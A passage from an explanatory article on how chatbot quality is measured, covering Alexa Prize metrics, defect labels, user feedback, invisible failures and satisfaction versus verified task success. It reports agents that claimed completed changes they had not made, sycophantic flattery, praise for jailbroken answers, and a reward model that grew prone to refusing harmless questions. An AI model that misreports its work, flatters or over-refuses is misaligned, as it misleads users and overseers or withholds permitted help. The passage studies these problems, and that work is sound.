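Software handled the measures of topic. A classifier assigned each message to one of 26 broad topics, such as sports or politics. Topic depth is the average number of turns that a conversation stays on one topic. If a conversation has *m* stretches on a single topic and stretch *j* lasts $l_j$ turns, its depth is

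$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} l_j$$

A conversation with four turns about music followed by two about politics has a depth of three, the average length of its two single-topic stretches. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (Guo, Metallinou and colleagues, 2018) describes this calculation, which counts only stretches of at least two turns.

Topic entropy measures how evenly a bot's conversations are spread over the topics. If a share $p_k$ of them belongs to topic *k*, the entropy is

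$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A bot that discusses only films has an entropy of 0. One that splits its conversations equally between films and music has an entropy of 1, and an even spread over all 26 topics gives 4.7. Venkatesh and colleagues measured topic coverage by dividing a bot's average entropy by its standard deviation. They also counted how many different topic-specific words the bot used, such as "Obama" or "NBA".

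These measures are limited by the accuracy of the classifier, which chose the right topic 82.4% of the time on Amazon's test data. If its errors were independent, it would label all eight messages in a four-turn stretch correctly only about 21% of the time. One wrong label in the middle splits a stretch in two, so the classifier's errors probably made conversations look shallower than they were. Guo and colleagues had no correct topic labels for the conversations themselves and checked the results by reading examples.

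### What matched the ratings

Venkatesh and colleagues calculated each measure for every bot and correlated it with the bots' average ratings:

| Measure | How Amazon obtained it | Correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Ratings from recruited users | 0.93 |
| Response error rate | Human annotation | −0.88 |
| Median duration | Conversation log | 0.81 |
| Topic depth | Topic classifier | 0.73 |
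| Frequency of topic words | Topic classifier | 0.37 |
| Topic coverage | Topic classifier | 0.24 |
| Size of topic vocabulary | Topic classifier | 0.07 |

The two strongest results required human ratings. To measure engagement, Amazon recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users, who scored over 10,000 conversations. They gave an average of 2.4 stars, compared with 3 from ordinary users, but ranked the bots in much the same order.

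Correlations across so few bots are imprecise. With 15 bots, the 95% range is about 0.35 to 0.90 for topic depth and about −0.46 to 0.56 for vocabulary, so the near-zero result for vocabulary does not rule out a moderate positive or negative correlation. In a single month of data, Guo and colleagues found that topic depth correlated with ratings about as strongly as the error rate did (0.71 and −0.72).

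A metric can also track ratings across bots but poorly predict the ratings of single conversations. Median duration had a correlation of 0.81 here, yet *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* found that the length of individual Alexa Prize conversations was unrelated to their ratings. Venkatesh and colleagues' model for predicting individual ratings used the words of each turn, the overlap between what the user and the bot said, the length of the conversation and the bot's response time. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.35.

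Error rates still came from human annotation three years later, in the third Alexa Prize in 2020. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, by Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, reports rates of 8.6% for the highest-rated bot and 10.9% for the 2018 winner. Amazon had kept the 2018 winner running on a small share of traffic as a reference, which makes it easier to tell whether a difference comes from a better bot or a change in the audience. Gabriel and colleagues still found it hard to predict the ratings of individual conversations.

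### Why agreement with ratings is not enough

Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that their metrics can stand in for human judgment, because they correlate with ratings, and that they provide detail that ratings miss. Both are reasonable hopes, but the same correlation cannot support both. A metric that matched ratings perfectly could estimate them for conversations that nobody rated, but it would add no detail beyond the ratings and would copy their biases, including users' liking for flattery. A metric that differs from ratings may be detecting a failure that users overlook, or it may be measuring nothing useful.

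The paper's combined score shows why it is hard to check a metric against user ratings. In one version, a bot earned a point for each of ten measures on which it came close to the two bots with the highest user ratings. This score correlated with ratings at 0.66, lower than duration alone, even though two of the ten measures in the paper's worked example were themselves user ratings. The extra measures may have added information that users missed, or only noise.

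Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations contain a false claim that no user notices, and 80% of users are satisfied both in those conversations and in the rest. One metric flags exactly those 100 conversations, and another flags 100 at random.

| | Perfect detector | Random flags |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users among flagged conversations | 80% | 80% |
| Satisfied users among the rest | 80% | 80% |
| Flagged conversations with a false claim | 100% | 10% |

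Both metrics have no correlation with satisfaction, and no number of ratings could separate them. The last row requires someone to check the claims.

Guo and colleagues found a real example of repetitive talk when they compared the topic words used by the six highest-ranked bots. Five of the bots used between 1,944 and 3,159 different topic words, and the sixth used only 904. The sixth bot still used topic words about 18,600 times in total (its vocabulary multiplied by the average number of uses per word), close to the 19,700 of the bot with the largest vocabulary. Its small vocabulary therefore came from repetition rather than from talking less. Its users brought up about as many subjects as other bots' users did, so they did not cause the repetition. Yet it averaged 3.13 stars, slightly more than the 3.06 of a bot that used 3,022 different topic words.

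Guo and colleagues suggest that customers did not notice the repetition because most of them talked to any one bot only a handful of times. A daily user would soon hear the same things again. This explanation is plausible, but the competition's data offer little support for it. Venkatesh and colleagues found that ratings from customers who had talked to the same bot at least twice were just as unrelated to vocabulary size (0.05). Two conversations may be too few for boredom to set in, so a fair test would have to follow regular users for weeks.

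A metric may also fail to match users' ratings because users want different things. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges' scores with those that 90 people gave to 6,474 answers while planning recipes, gifts, trips or how to learn a skill. Judges given no information about the person had correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 with that person's scores. A judge that also had a summary of the person's earlier scores and preferences reached 0.36, but a much simpler method that reused the person's past scores reached 0.33, so most of the gain probably came from knowing how that person rates. The low correlations for the other judges therefore do not prove that they misjudged the answers.

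### Labels for specific defects

The most direct way to check a metric is to have people label a particular defect and compare the metric with their labels. The question has to be specific enough for two people to give the same answer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify a large sample of conversations. According to Thoughtful Technologist's commentary of the same name, the study checked its classifiers on only 149 public conversations. Human annotators agreed moderately about the topic (a kappa of 0.46) but hardly at all about the quality of the interaction (0.13). We learn little about the software by comparing it with the quality labels, because the annotators agreed on them only slightly more than they would by chance.

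*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) replaced the general question with 16 yes-or-no questions about every response, such as whether it contradicts something the bot said earlier, gets a fact wrong, or ignores what the user just said. Paid annotators applied this method, called ABC-Eval, to 400 conversations of about 30 turns each between students and four chatbots.

The 16 questions formed eight tasks, and annotators had to train for each one. They labelled three specially written conversations and, after each, saw where their labels differed from the correct ones and why. Only those who made very few mistakes on the third could go on to label real conversations. A second person also labelled 100 of the conversations, and agreement was higher for most of these questions than for ratings from one to five.

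Specific labels also showed differences between the bots that general ratings did not. With 32 conversations per bot, the rate of factual errors differed significantly between all six pairs of bots, while a one-to-five rating of overall quality differed significantly between only one pair.

Finch and colleagues then checked which labels predicted the overall ratings from the students who had held the conversations. Violations of common sense were among the best predictors, and contradictions, irrelevant replies and failures of empathy also helped predict ratings. Factual errors were a poor predictor, so a company that kept only the metrics that match ratings would discard the one that distinguished these bots most clearly. The students may not have noticed the false statements, or may not have cared about them in casual conversation, but a false statement is a defect either way. If a metric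 matches reviewed labels, a company has grounds to keep it even when it doesn't predict ratings.

About 15% to 20% of the bots' responses violated common sense and about 10% ignored the user, but the bots date from 2021 and these rates are now of historical interest. The time needed to label such errors is more relevant today. The final set of questions took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for a set of one-to-five ratings of the whole conversation. At that pace, labeling 400 conversations takes about 100 hours instead of 19.

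Researchers can reuse the labels to test any number of automatic detectors. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) tested detectors for nine of the behaviours on 1,634 responses from the same collection. However, the labels cover only defects that someone has defined, so testing a metric on a new kind of failure requires new labels.

### Planted errors

Researchers can also damage good answers on purpose, so they know in advance what a metric should catch. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this with simple edits that work in many languages. It cuts off the end of an answer, shuffles the sentences, changes numbers, removes names or pads the answer with repeated sentences. A padded answer is longer but strictly worse, so a judge that prefers it is rewarding length.

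A metric that flagged everything would catch every planted error, so a fair test also needs harmless changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs edits that should reverse a judge's verdict with layout or wording changes that should not affect it. *MAWILE* (2026), which brings together several earlier tests of this kind, requires testers to state how each type of edit should affect the verdict. These tests measure a metric's sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound cases it leaves unflagged.

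*Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) evaluates a rule-based check for information that silently disappears when software passes a conversation between different companies' language models. The check caught 74.9% of 2,129 planted faults and raised no false alarms on 335 harmless changes, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 1%.

The researchers also tried the check on real faults from past bug reports. It caught 13 of the 16 they could replay from one set, but only 9 of 17 from another. These samples are small, but they illustrate the main weakness of planted errors, which is that real failures may be subtler or different in kind. A metric that catches every altered number could still miss an answer with correct numbers and a wrong conclusion.

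Planting errors can also go wrong when an edit leaves the answer no worse or damages it in an unintended way. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for research agents, people compared the original and edited versions side by side to confirm that each edit had introduced the intended error. This check matters because a judge may be right to ignore an edit. Researchers also inspected the pairs by hand in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), where a small judge changed its verdict as intended in only 37.7% of 493 cases.

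### Outcomes and later behaviour

If the user wanted something done, records can show whether it happened. The airline could take 1,000 conversations about changing a flight, have an LLM judge mark each as a success or a failure, and compare the verdicts with the booking system:

| Judge's verdict | Booking changed | Booking not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 810 | 90 |
| Failure | 10 | 90 |

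In this invented example, the judge is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases but detects only half of the 180 bookings that did not change. The airline could use the database for flight changes and rely on the judge only for requests that leave no record. It would then have to assume that the judge does about as well on those requests, which the comparison can't establish.

Records are also incomplete evidence of whether a chatbot succeeded. If a passenger decides not to change her flight after learning the price, an unchanged booking is the correct result. Even when the booking does change, the record does not prove that the chatbot quoted the right fee.

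What users do later can fill some of these gaps. A passenger who phones the helpline about the same flight the next day probably did not get what she needed, even if she thanked the chatbot. Park and colleagues' five-minute wait for cancellations relies on the same idea. Return visits are harder to interpret. Someone may return to a chatbot because it helped, because it failed the first time, or because the company offers no other way to get help. Return visits are a particularly poor check on flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to go back to the sycophantic chatbot.

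### What the next message reveals

Later behaviour can take days to collect, but the user's next message is already in the log. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in these messages in WildChat and in LMSYS, a public collection from people comparing models on the Arena website. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback:

- rephrasing the request
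- pointing out an error
- pointing out an error and correcting it
- asking for something the answer left out

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two annotators agreed well on whether a message contained positive feedback, negative feedback or none (a kappa of 0.74). More than half of these messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, look for feedback in the same conversations. It found 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. So for every 100 messages with feedback, it would find about 36, miss about 64, and wrongly flag about 23 others.

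Even these figures make the detector look better than it is. Combined with its overall accuracy of 41.6%, they imply that about two-thirds of the messages contained feedback, so a program that flagged every message would have been right 67% of the time and missed no feedback.

The choice of test greatly affected the results. On an easier set of short excerpts, the same detector found 69.2% of the feedback. Every message in that set contained feedback, so every flag was bound to be correct. Such a test cannot show how a detector will behave on ordinary conversations.

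### How much feedback do users write?

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used gpt-oss-120b to classify the follow-up messages in 10,000 samples from WildChat. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. If only the messages with explicit feedback were counted as ratings, about 6% would be positive. Contented users usually move on without commenting, so this figure has the same kind of selection effect as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

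Peng and colleagues checked 200 of the classifications by hand and found that most of the positive and negative labels were right. Of the messages without explicit feedback, about 86% were new requests and 14% were questions about the previous answer.

These results are hard to reconcile with the human labels. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback. But counting every question about the previous answer would raise Peng and colleagues' share only from 18% to about 29%. The small number of conversations and the difference between human and machine reading may account for the rest. Two companies with identical logs could therefore report very different complaint rates, and a rate is meaningful only when compared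 with others that use the same definition and detector.

### When praise is a bad sign

Correctly detected feedback can still mislead about quality. Liu and colleagues compared the requests that came before praise, before complaints and before neither, using 1,000 of each from both collections. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests it might have refused. Many of the praised requests in LMSYS were attempts at "jailbreaking", which means using prompts to get around a model's safety rules. The size of the effect is uncertain because the weak detector selected the messages, but the examples leave little doubt that it exists.

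Peng and colleagues saw the reverse, in which users complained after a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. They were building a reward model, which scores answers for use in training, from 186,000 examples of users' reactions. An automatic check found about 572 complaints about justified refusals, only 0.3% of the examples, and they corrected the labels. On test questions where a refusal was the right answer, a model trained on the corrected labels preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a version trained without the corrections.

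The corrections made the model better at recognising justified refusals, but also more likely to choose unjustified ones. On harmless questions that deserved a normal answer, the corrected model chose that answer 72.0% of the time, compared with 97.0% without the corrections.

### Dissatisfaction that users do not put into words

Annotators can label only the complaints they recognise, so their labels can't show how many dissatisfied users never complain. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to pick out the user messages that came straight after those answers. In the English part of the data, these made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages from 107 conversations.

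Each detector ranked the messages from most to least suspicious. Its score is the share of its flags that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. The best detectors scored about 33%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing, so roughly two in three of their flags were wrong on average.

More context did not always help. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when it saw only the user's message, but 20% when it also saw the chatbot's previous answer, perhaps partly because it mistook a change of subject for annoyance. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 33% from the user's message and 32% from the chatbot's answer alone, so the user's reaction was hardly more informative than the answer.

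Dissatisfaction is hard to detect from a user's reply because satisfied users can send the same words. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and replied "SHORTER" to the result. Another received ten unusual uses for a brick and replied "5 more". Both had marked the answer as dissatisfying.

Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some detectors. One method that looks for unusual messages improved from 20% to 33% when it was given both messages, apparently because some annoyed users become terse or change their style. But it gave "5 more" a low score because the user's previous message was "10 more" and the style had not changed. The comparison did not clearly help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, but there were only 6 to 26 conversations per language, so the difference could be chance.

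Another limitation of the English data is that messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have made the trained detectors look better than they are. A newer model might improve on GPT-5.1, but no model can reliably detect dissatisfaction when satisfied and dissatisfied users write exactly the same thing.

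## Which failures do automatic checks find that users never mark?

Users can only complain about failures they notice, and they don't always complain about those. A failure is invisible when the user gives no overt sign in the conversation that anything went wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count such failures in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They first published the paper in March 2026 and later revised it with a new method.

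In the revised version, language models labelled 100,000 conversations and found a failure in 63% of them. Users did not react to any problem in 79% of these failed conversations, reacted to the failure in 12%, and caught some problems but missed others in 9%.

To label a conversation, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) first read it separately, turn by turn, and tag any of more than 60 possible signals, such as a factual error, a correction by the user or a repeated request. Then Claude Opus 4.6 classifies the conversation from the tags alone. The translator's chat about her tax return might get the tags "factual error" and "false confidence" but no tag for a complaint, so Claude Opus 4.6 would classify it as an invisible failure.

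Potts and Sudhof sort these failures into eight types. The examples here are invented:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it | A student gets the wrong author for a quotation and asks for help citing him |
| Silent mismatch | The answer is competent but serves a different goal | A tenant asks how to get a deposit back and learns how landlords must store it |
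| Walkaway | The user leaves without getting what they needed | A traveller asks for a route without trains, gets one with a train and writes nothing more |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the original goal | A packing list turns into an essay about the destination |
| Death spiral | The chatbot repeats itself despite corrections | Three drafts of a letter keep the paragraph the user wanted to drop |
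| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses an earlier statement without admitting it | A plant is safe for cats in one answer and poisonous in the next |
| Partial recovery | The chatbot or the user fixes only part of a failure | A corrected budget has the right total but still omits the rent |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal goes unmet and no other type fits | |

In the first version, drift and the confidence trap were the most common types of failure, and each outnumbered the failures that users reacted to. A company that looked only for complaints and corrections would have missed more than three-quarters of the failed conversations.

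### Most of the silent users had no chance to object

In about 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and got one answer. Every failure in such a conversation is invisible by definition, because a user can react in the text only by sending another message. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell from 79% to 50%.

These two figures make it possible to estimate how much of the result comes from one-message conversations. If *x* is their share of all failed conversations, then

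$$x\times 100\% + (1-x)\times 50\% = 79\%$$

which gives an *x* of 58%. Out of every 100 failed conversations:

| | One user message | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User reacted to at least one failure | 0 | 21 |
| User reacted to none | 58 | 21 |

Nearly three-quarters of the invisible failures therefore come from conversations in which the user asked only once and had no opportunity to object. These failures still matter because the user can leave with a wrong answer, but they are not evidence that users overlook mistakes.

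Even the 50% figure probably overstates how often users miss a failure they could have pointed out. Nobody replies to the last answer in a conversation, so a mistake there goes unmarked however obvious it was. Users who keep writing react quite often. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found written feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one turn.

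A user who leaves may also be satisfied. Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway the hardest type to identify because "the absence of a signal IS the signal". Someone who asks for ten names for a cat, likes the third and closes the window produces the same log as someone who hates all ten and closes it. The judge's label is therefore a guess, based only on comparing the last answer with the request.

### How reliable are the labels?

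Potts and Sudhof measured how well models agreed on whether a conversation contained a visible failure, an invisible one, both or neither. Kappa was 0.84 when the models worked only from the tags and 0.62 when they read the conversation instead. The tags make the verdicts more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because two models given the same mistaken tag will agree on the same mistaken verdict.

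Agreement on the types also depended on the tags. Models that read the conversations had a kappa of 0.68 for the death spiral, which is easy to see in the text, and about 0.5 for the confidence trap and the silent mismatch. Their kappa for the walkaway was only 0.16, compared with 0.81 from the tags.

The tags are most reliable when they describe what the user did. Agreement between models, measured by kappa, was 0.81 for praise from the user and 0.70 for a correction, but 0.49 for a factual error and 0.20 for an unstated assumption by the chatbot. An invisible failure requires both a failure and a silent user, and models agree fairly well on whether the user was silent but much less on whether anything had gone wrong.

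In the first version, Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations alongside the model's analysis and judged the labels to be high quality. They report that the model often found problems they would have overlooked. That may well be true, but it is easier to agree with a label after reading the argument for it than to arrive at it independently.

The choice of what counts as a failure had a much larger effect. The first version counted only conversations tagged as having missed the user's goal, about 18% of 168,563. The revised version found a failure in 63% because a problem anywhere in the conversation could count, even if the user got something useful in the end. The invisible share hardly changed, rising from 78% to 79%. This offers limited reassurance because both versions drew on the same collection, in which most conversations contain only one user message.

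A single popular prompt may have raised the failure rate further. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof studied about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and found that 4,335 used variations of one viral template, which asked ChatGPT to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. These conversations all took place before October 2024 and made up about a quarter of the sample up to then. The results often did not match what the user had specified. If the template was equally common among the 100,000 conversations, it could account for a good part of the 63%.

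The 63% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT failed its users, even in 2023. The finding that many failures draw no complaint is much more reliable, because it holds under both definitions and in the longer conversations.

### Did newer models fix the problem?

Most of the WildChat answers come from models that are now more than two years old. In the first version, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether 1,044 of the failures would persist with a more capable model. It answered "probably" or "definitely" for 94% of them. Its main reason was that in 79% of the failures, the chatbot gave a fluent answer when it should have asked what the user meant, which greater ability alone might not fix.

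In the revised version, Potts and Sudhof tested this more directly by having newer models answer 2,000 of the prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, a drop of at least three-quarters, so the 94% forecast seems to have been far too pessimistic. The models may still guess when they should ask, but their guesses evidently suit the request more often. This habit is also hard to measure, because models agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.21) on whether a chatbot should have asked for clarification.

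The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Potts and Sudhof point out that their original judge was much more capable than the model it was judging, which helped it spot mistakes. A judge has no such advantage over a model of its own generation. No users saw the new answers, so the rerun also cannot show what share of the remaining failures would be invisible. That share could be higher than before if better models eliminate obvious blunders but still make subtler errors.

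### Who notices a failure?

*A paradox of AI fluency* examines whether people who are skilled at using AI notice more failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each user's fluency from the conversation, using behaviours such as refining a request over several turns and questioning the answers. This comparison leaves out the Midjourney prompts and another large group of unusual conversations. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages:

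| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Conversations with only invisible failures, per 100 | 21 | 14 |
| Conversations with only visible failures, per 100 | 3 | 38 |

By the models' labels, failures are less than three times as common among the most fluent users as among the least fluent. A company that counted only visible failures would think they were 13 times as common. It might then focus on the most fluent users' problems, even though the least fluent users have more failures that go unmentioned.

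Experts fail more often partly because they attempt harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. After controlling for complexity, subject and conversation length, Potts and Sudhof still found that fluent users were more likely to succeed and to react when something failed.

However, the link between fluency and visible failures comes partly from how fluency is measured. Challenging a bad answer raises a user's fluency grade and also makes the failure visible. A fairer test would measure users' skill before the conversation starts.

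Whether a failure is visible also depends on the subject. In the first version of the main study, software development had an unusually high rate of visible failures. A programmer can run the code and see an error message within seconds, while someone who asks about history or law may have no quick way to check the answer.

### Silence in the text is not silence in the ratings

WildChat can't show whether users would have given these failures a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, because the dataset has no field for ratings. The fields listed on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, include each conversation's text, time, language and country, and automatic scores for offensive content. The study therefore shows that users often write nothing about a failure, but the claim that ratings would miss the same failures is an inference.

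The inference could be wrong in either direction. Some users complain in the chat but never touch a button. Others, including some that Saito and colleagues studied, mark an answer as dissatisfying and then send an ordinary follow-up such as "5 more". To test whether people approve of failures, researchers need conversations with both a satisfaction rating and an independent check of whether the task succeeded.

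### Satisfied customers whose task had failed

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) made this comparison for customer-service agents in *GAUGE*. They used τ²-bench, a test in which a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange an order or change a flight. The agent can look up and change records. At the end, a program compares the shop's or airline's database with the state it should be in, so the result doesn't depend on how the conversation sounded.

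Three people then read 150 of the conversations, without seeing the agent's actions or the test result, and rated their satisfaction from one to seven. Bodhwani and colleagues counted a score of five or more as satisfied.

| Panel's verdict | Conversations | Task failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 40 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 110 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All | 150 | 86 | 57.3% |

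The 57.5% is more striking because satisfied customers' tasks failed at almost the same rate as other people's. The panel's satisfaction therefore did not help predict whether a task had succeeded, and neither did members' ratings of helpfulness, clarity, politeness and whether they would come back.

With only 40 satisfying conversations, the margin of error on the 57.5% is about 15 percentage points. The ratings of all 150 conversations are stronger evidence. Their correlation with success was −0.15, with a 95% range from about −0.30 to 0.01, so a useful positive link is unlikely in this sample. Noise in the ratings is a poor explanation for this result, since the three raters agreed well (an alpha of 0.79).

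In one conversation, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, size small. The agent confirmed his identity, listed the options and reported that it had made both changes. The panel gave it 5.5 out of seven. Twelve of the agent's 13 actions were correct, but it left one order unchanged, which the customer would discover only when the wrong shirt arrived.

### Is a panel like a live user?

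The panel members only read about a T-shirt order, in which a language model played the customer. Real customers have a stake in the result and might ask to see the updated order before leaving. They may also rate the service days later, after the parcel arrives.

Bodhwani and colleagues also told the panel to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics" and warned them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. These instructions make a gap between satisfaction and success more likely. In many live surveys, customers answer a question closer to whether their problem was solved, and their answers might match the outcome better, at least when they can tell whether it was.

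The choice of agents probably also widened the gap. The panel's sample included agents that Bodhwani and colleagues had deliberately impaired, for instance by limiting how much they could write. One had to stop after six steps, before it could change anything. It completed none of its tasks, but the panel gave it an average rating of 4.64, higher than any of the three versions the researchers had classed as good beforehand. Each of its messages sounded helpful, and the conversation ended before the customer had any reason to be disappointed. Few companies would release an agent that never finishes a task, so satisfaction may match success more closely in ordinary use.

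Tutoring provides a check with different conversations and different raters. In a set of 50 maths lessons from another test, SimulatorArena, people gave 31 lessons at least eight out of ten, and 12 of those 31 (38.7%) had reached a wrong answer. With so few lessons, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%. In one lesson rated ten out of ten, the student had to work out how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, which gives 330 in total, but then said the answer was 165 and congratulated the student.

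On the airline tasks, a language model playing an ordinary shopper, rather than a human rater, judged 523 conversations satisfying, but 325 of them (62.1%) had failed. In retail, the corresponding rate was 24.1%. The difference depends partly on how often the agents failed at each kind of task, so it does not prove that airline customers are easier to fool.

### What a judge needs to see

Bodhwani and colleagues compared two kinds of LLM judge on about 3,700 conversations with 25 versions of agents from six companies. One judge played the shopper, reading only the dialogue and rating how the service felt. The other played a supervisor and was given the customer's request, the company's rules and every action the agent took in the database.

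| Who was satisfied | Task failed among satisfying conversations | Task failed among all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| LLM as shopper, dialogue only | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| LLM as supervisor, with rules and actions | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The panel's row comes from a separate, smaller sample, so its failure rates are not comparable with those in the rows below. In the larger sample, the risk of failure was half as high with the supervisor's approval, but less than a fifth lower with the shopper's.

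The shopper makes the same mistake as the customer because it has the same evidence. As with the passenger's flight, the dialogue does not show whether the agent really changed an order, so a more intelligent reader could not tell either. The supervisor can check whether the action that should have changed the order is missing or contains the wrong size.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that access to evidence, rather than the judge's ability, determines how reliable a verdict is. Their comparison does not fully establish this, because they also gave the two judges different instructions. The shopper was asked how the conversation felt, and the supervisor was asked whether the agent had followed the rules and solved the problem. A judge that read only the dialogue but looked for signs of failure might have done better than the shopper. For example, it could have caught the mistake about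 the 330 passes, since the dialogue included the tutor's working.

Seeing more doesn't guarantee catching failures either. The supervisor gave the T-shirt conversation seven out of seven. Of the 63 customer-service conversations that the panel rated and the supervisor approved, 30 had failed.

### Why good averages can hide failed conversations

Other evidence suggests that satisfaction and success are quite closely related. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compared voice assistants on tasks whose steps software could verify. Progress on the tasks correlated at 0.87 with users' overall satisfaction. The researchers call this "only moderately" correlated, but it is far higher than any correlation in *GAUGE*'s panel.

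The two results are compatible if the 0.87 describes differences between assistants, as the breakdown by model suggests. An assistant that fails often will annoy enough people to lower its average rating, even if many individual failures go unnoticed. In the Alexa Prize, too, ratings ranked the bots well but were a poor guide to single conversations. Assistants with similar success rates are harder to rank. One completed 64.1% of the steps and averaged 4.27 out of six for satisfaction, while another completed 61.2% and averaged 4.43.

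*GAUGE* reports a similar contrast. When two agents' success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, every judge that Bodhwani and colleagues tested, including the shopper, preferred the worse agent in at most about 10% of pairs. When the rates were closer, the judges preferred the worse agent in 30% to 39% of pairs. A company choosing between two good versions of its chatbot usually faces a close comparison.

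### When do ratings miss a failure?

Ratings miss a failure when the evidence of it lies outside what the user can see or check. Suppose a share *v* of users can tell that their conversation failed, and a share *d* of those are dissatisfied. The rest are as likely to be dissatisfied as users whose conversation went well, a share *b*. The difference in dissatisfaction between failed and successful conversations is then

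$$vd+(1-v)b-b = v(d-b)$$

Suppose *d* is 80% and *b* is 20%. If 90% of users can detect the failure, as may happen with code that crashes, dissatisfaction is 54 percentage points higher when the chatbot fails. If only 10% can, as with an obscure tax rule, the difference is six points. If nobody can, the difference is zero, and ratings provide no information about that failure.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites on behalf of simulated users, and shows the effect of changing what those users can see. The users judged 56% of 800 failed tasks to be done when the agent reported back, but only 27% after a check of what had happened on the website. The tasks were the same, so the extra evidence is the most likely reason for the drop, though real people might be more or less trusting than simulated ones.

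An automatic check can find a failure that the user missed only if it has the evidence the user lacked. For the T-shirts, that evidence was in the shop's database. For the translator, it was in her country's tax rules, which she was asking about because she did not know them. For the people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, it appeared only later. The judges that labelled WildChat had no database to consult, but they had more knowledge than most of the users and more than the chatbot they were judging.

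Users don't mark some failures that they can easily see. In one example from the first version of Potts and Sudhof's study, a writer asked for a 50-word summary and got 100 words. Cutting the text may be quicker than complaining, but a simple word count would detect the failure even if the user didn't report it. In other cases, such as flattery, users like the behavior that harms them.

Users also have evidence that automatic checks lack. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which again uses simulated users, 4,594 conversations passed the task-completion check. In 43.8% of them, the chatbot still neglected at least one of the user's needs, often in how they wanted to be helped. One type of user doubted their own memory and wanted the chatbot to check a fact against their account or order record. Chatbots' average score for completing tasks was highest with these users, but their average score for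 meeting users' needs was lowest.

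## How many failures do automatic judges themselves miss?

Automatic judges can find failures that users never mark, but they also miss some. In tests of a chatbot that takes food and drink orders, automatic checks caught only about a fifth of the problems that people found by reading the conversations. Judges can also raise false alarms, and when a failure is rare, these can outnumber the correct ones.

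### The coffee orders that passed

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), who all work at the company Lumivate, studied an ordering agent that serves food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The agent searches the menu and fills a cart, and it should place the order only after the customer confirms it. For the tests, a script generated conversations with a Singapore coffee brand from 34 kinds of scenario, such as a group order or a cancellation. Each conversation had five to nine user messages.

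An LLM judge gave every conversation a pass or fail for understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising the service. It could also add a note describing a suspected bug. A separate release gate decided whether each conversation passed overall. As a standard for comparison, an analyst read every message and every action the agent took, and recorded only recurring problems.

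| Conversations | Problems confirmed by review | Caught automatically | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 9 recurring patterns | 2 (22%) | 6% to 55% |
| 100, including those 31 | 23 defects | 0 | 0% to 14% |

Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 18% of patterns were caught across all their batches, a figure they treat as a rough guide. The gate passed all 100 conversations in the second row, so the two catches in the first row apparently came from the judge's log of low scores.

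The checks did best on problems that show in a single reply and worst on those that only appear when someone compares several turns:

| Problem | What the judge has to compare | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented statistic | One reply | Medium |
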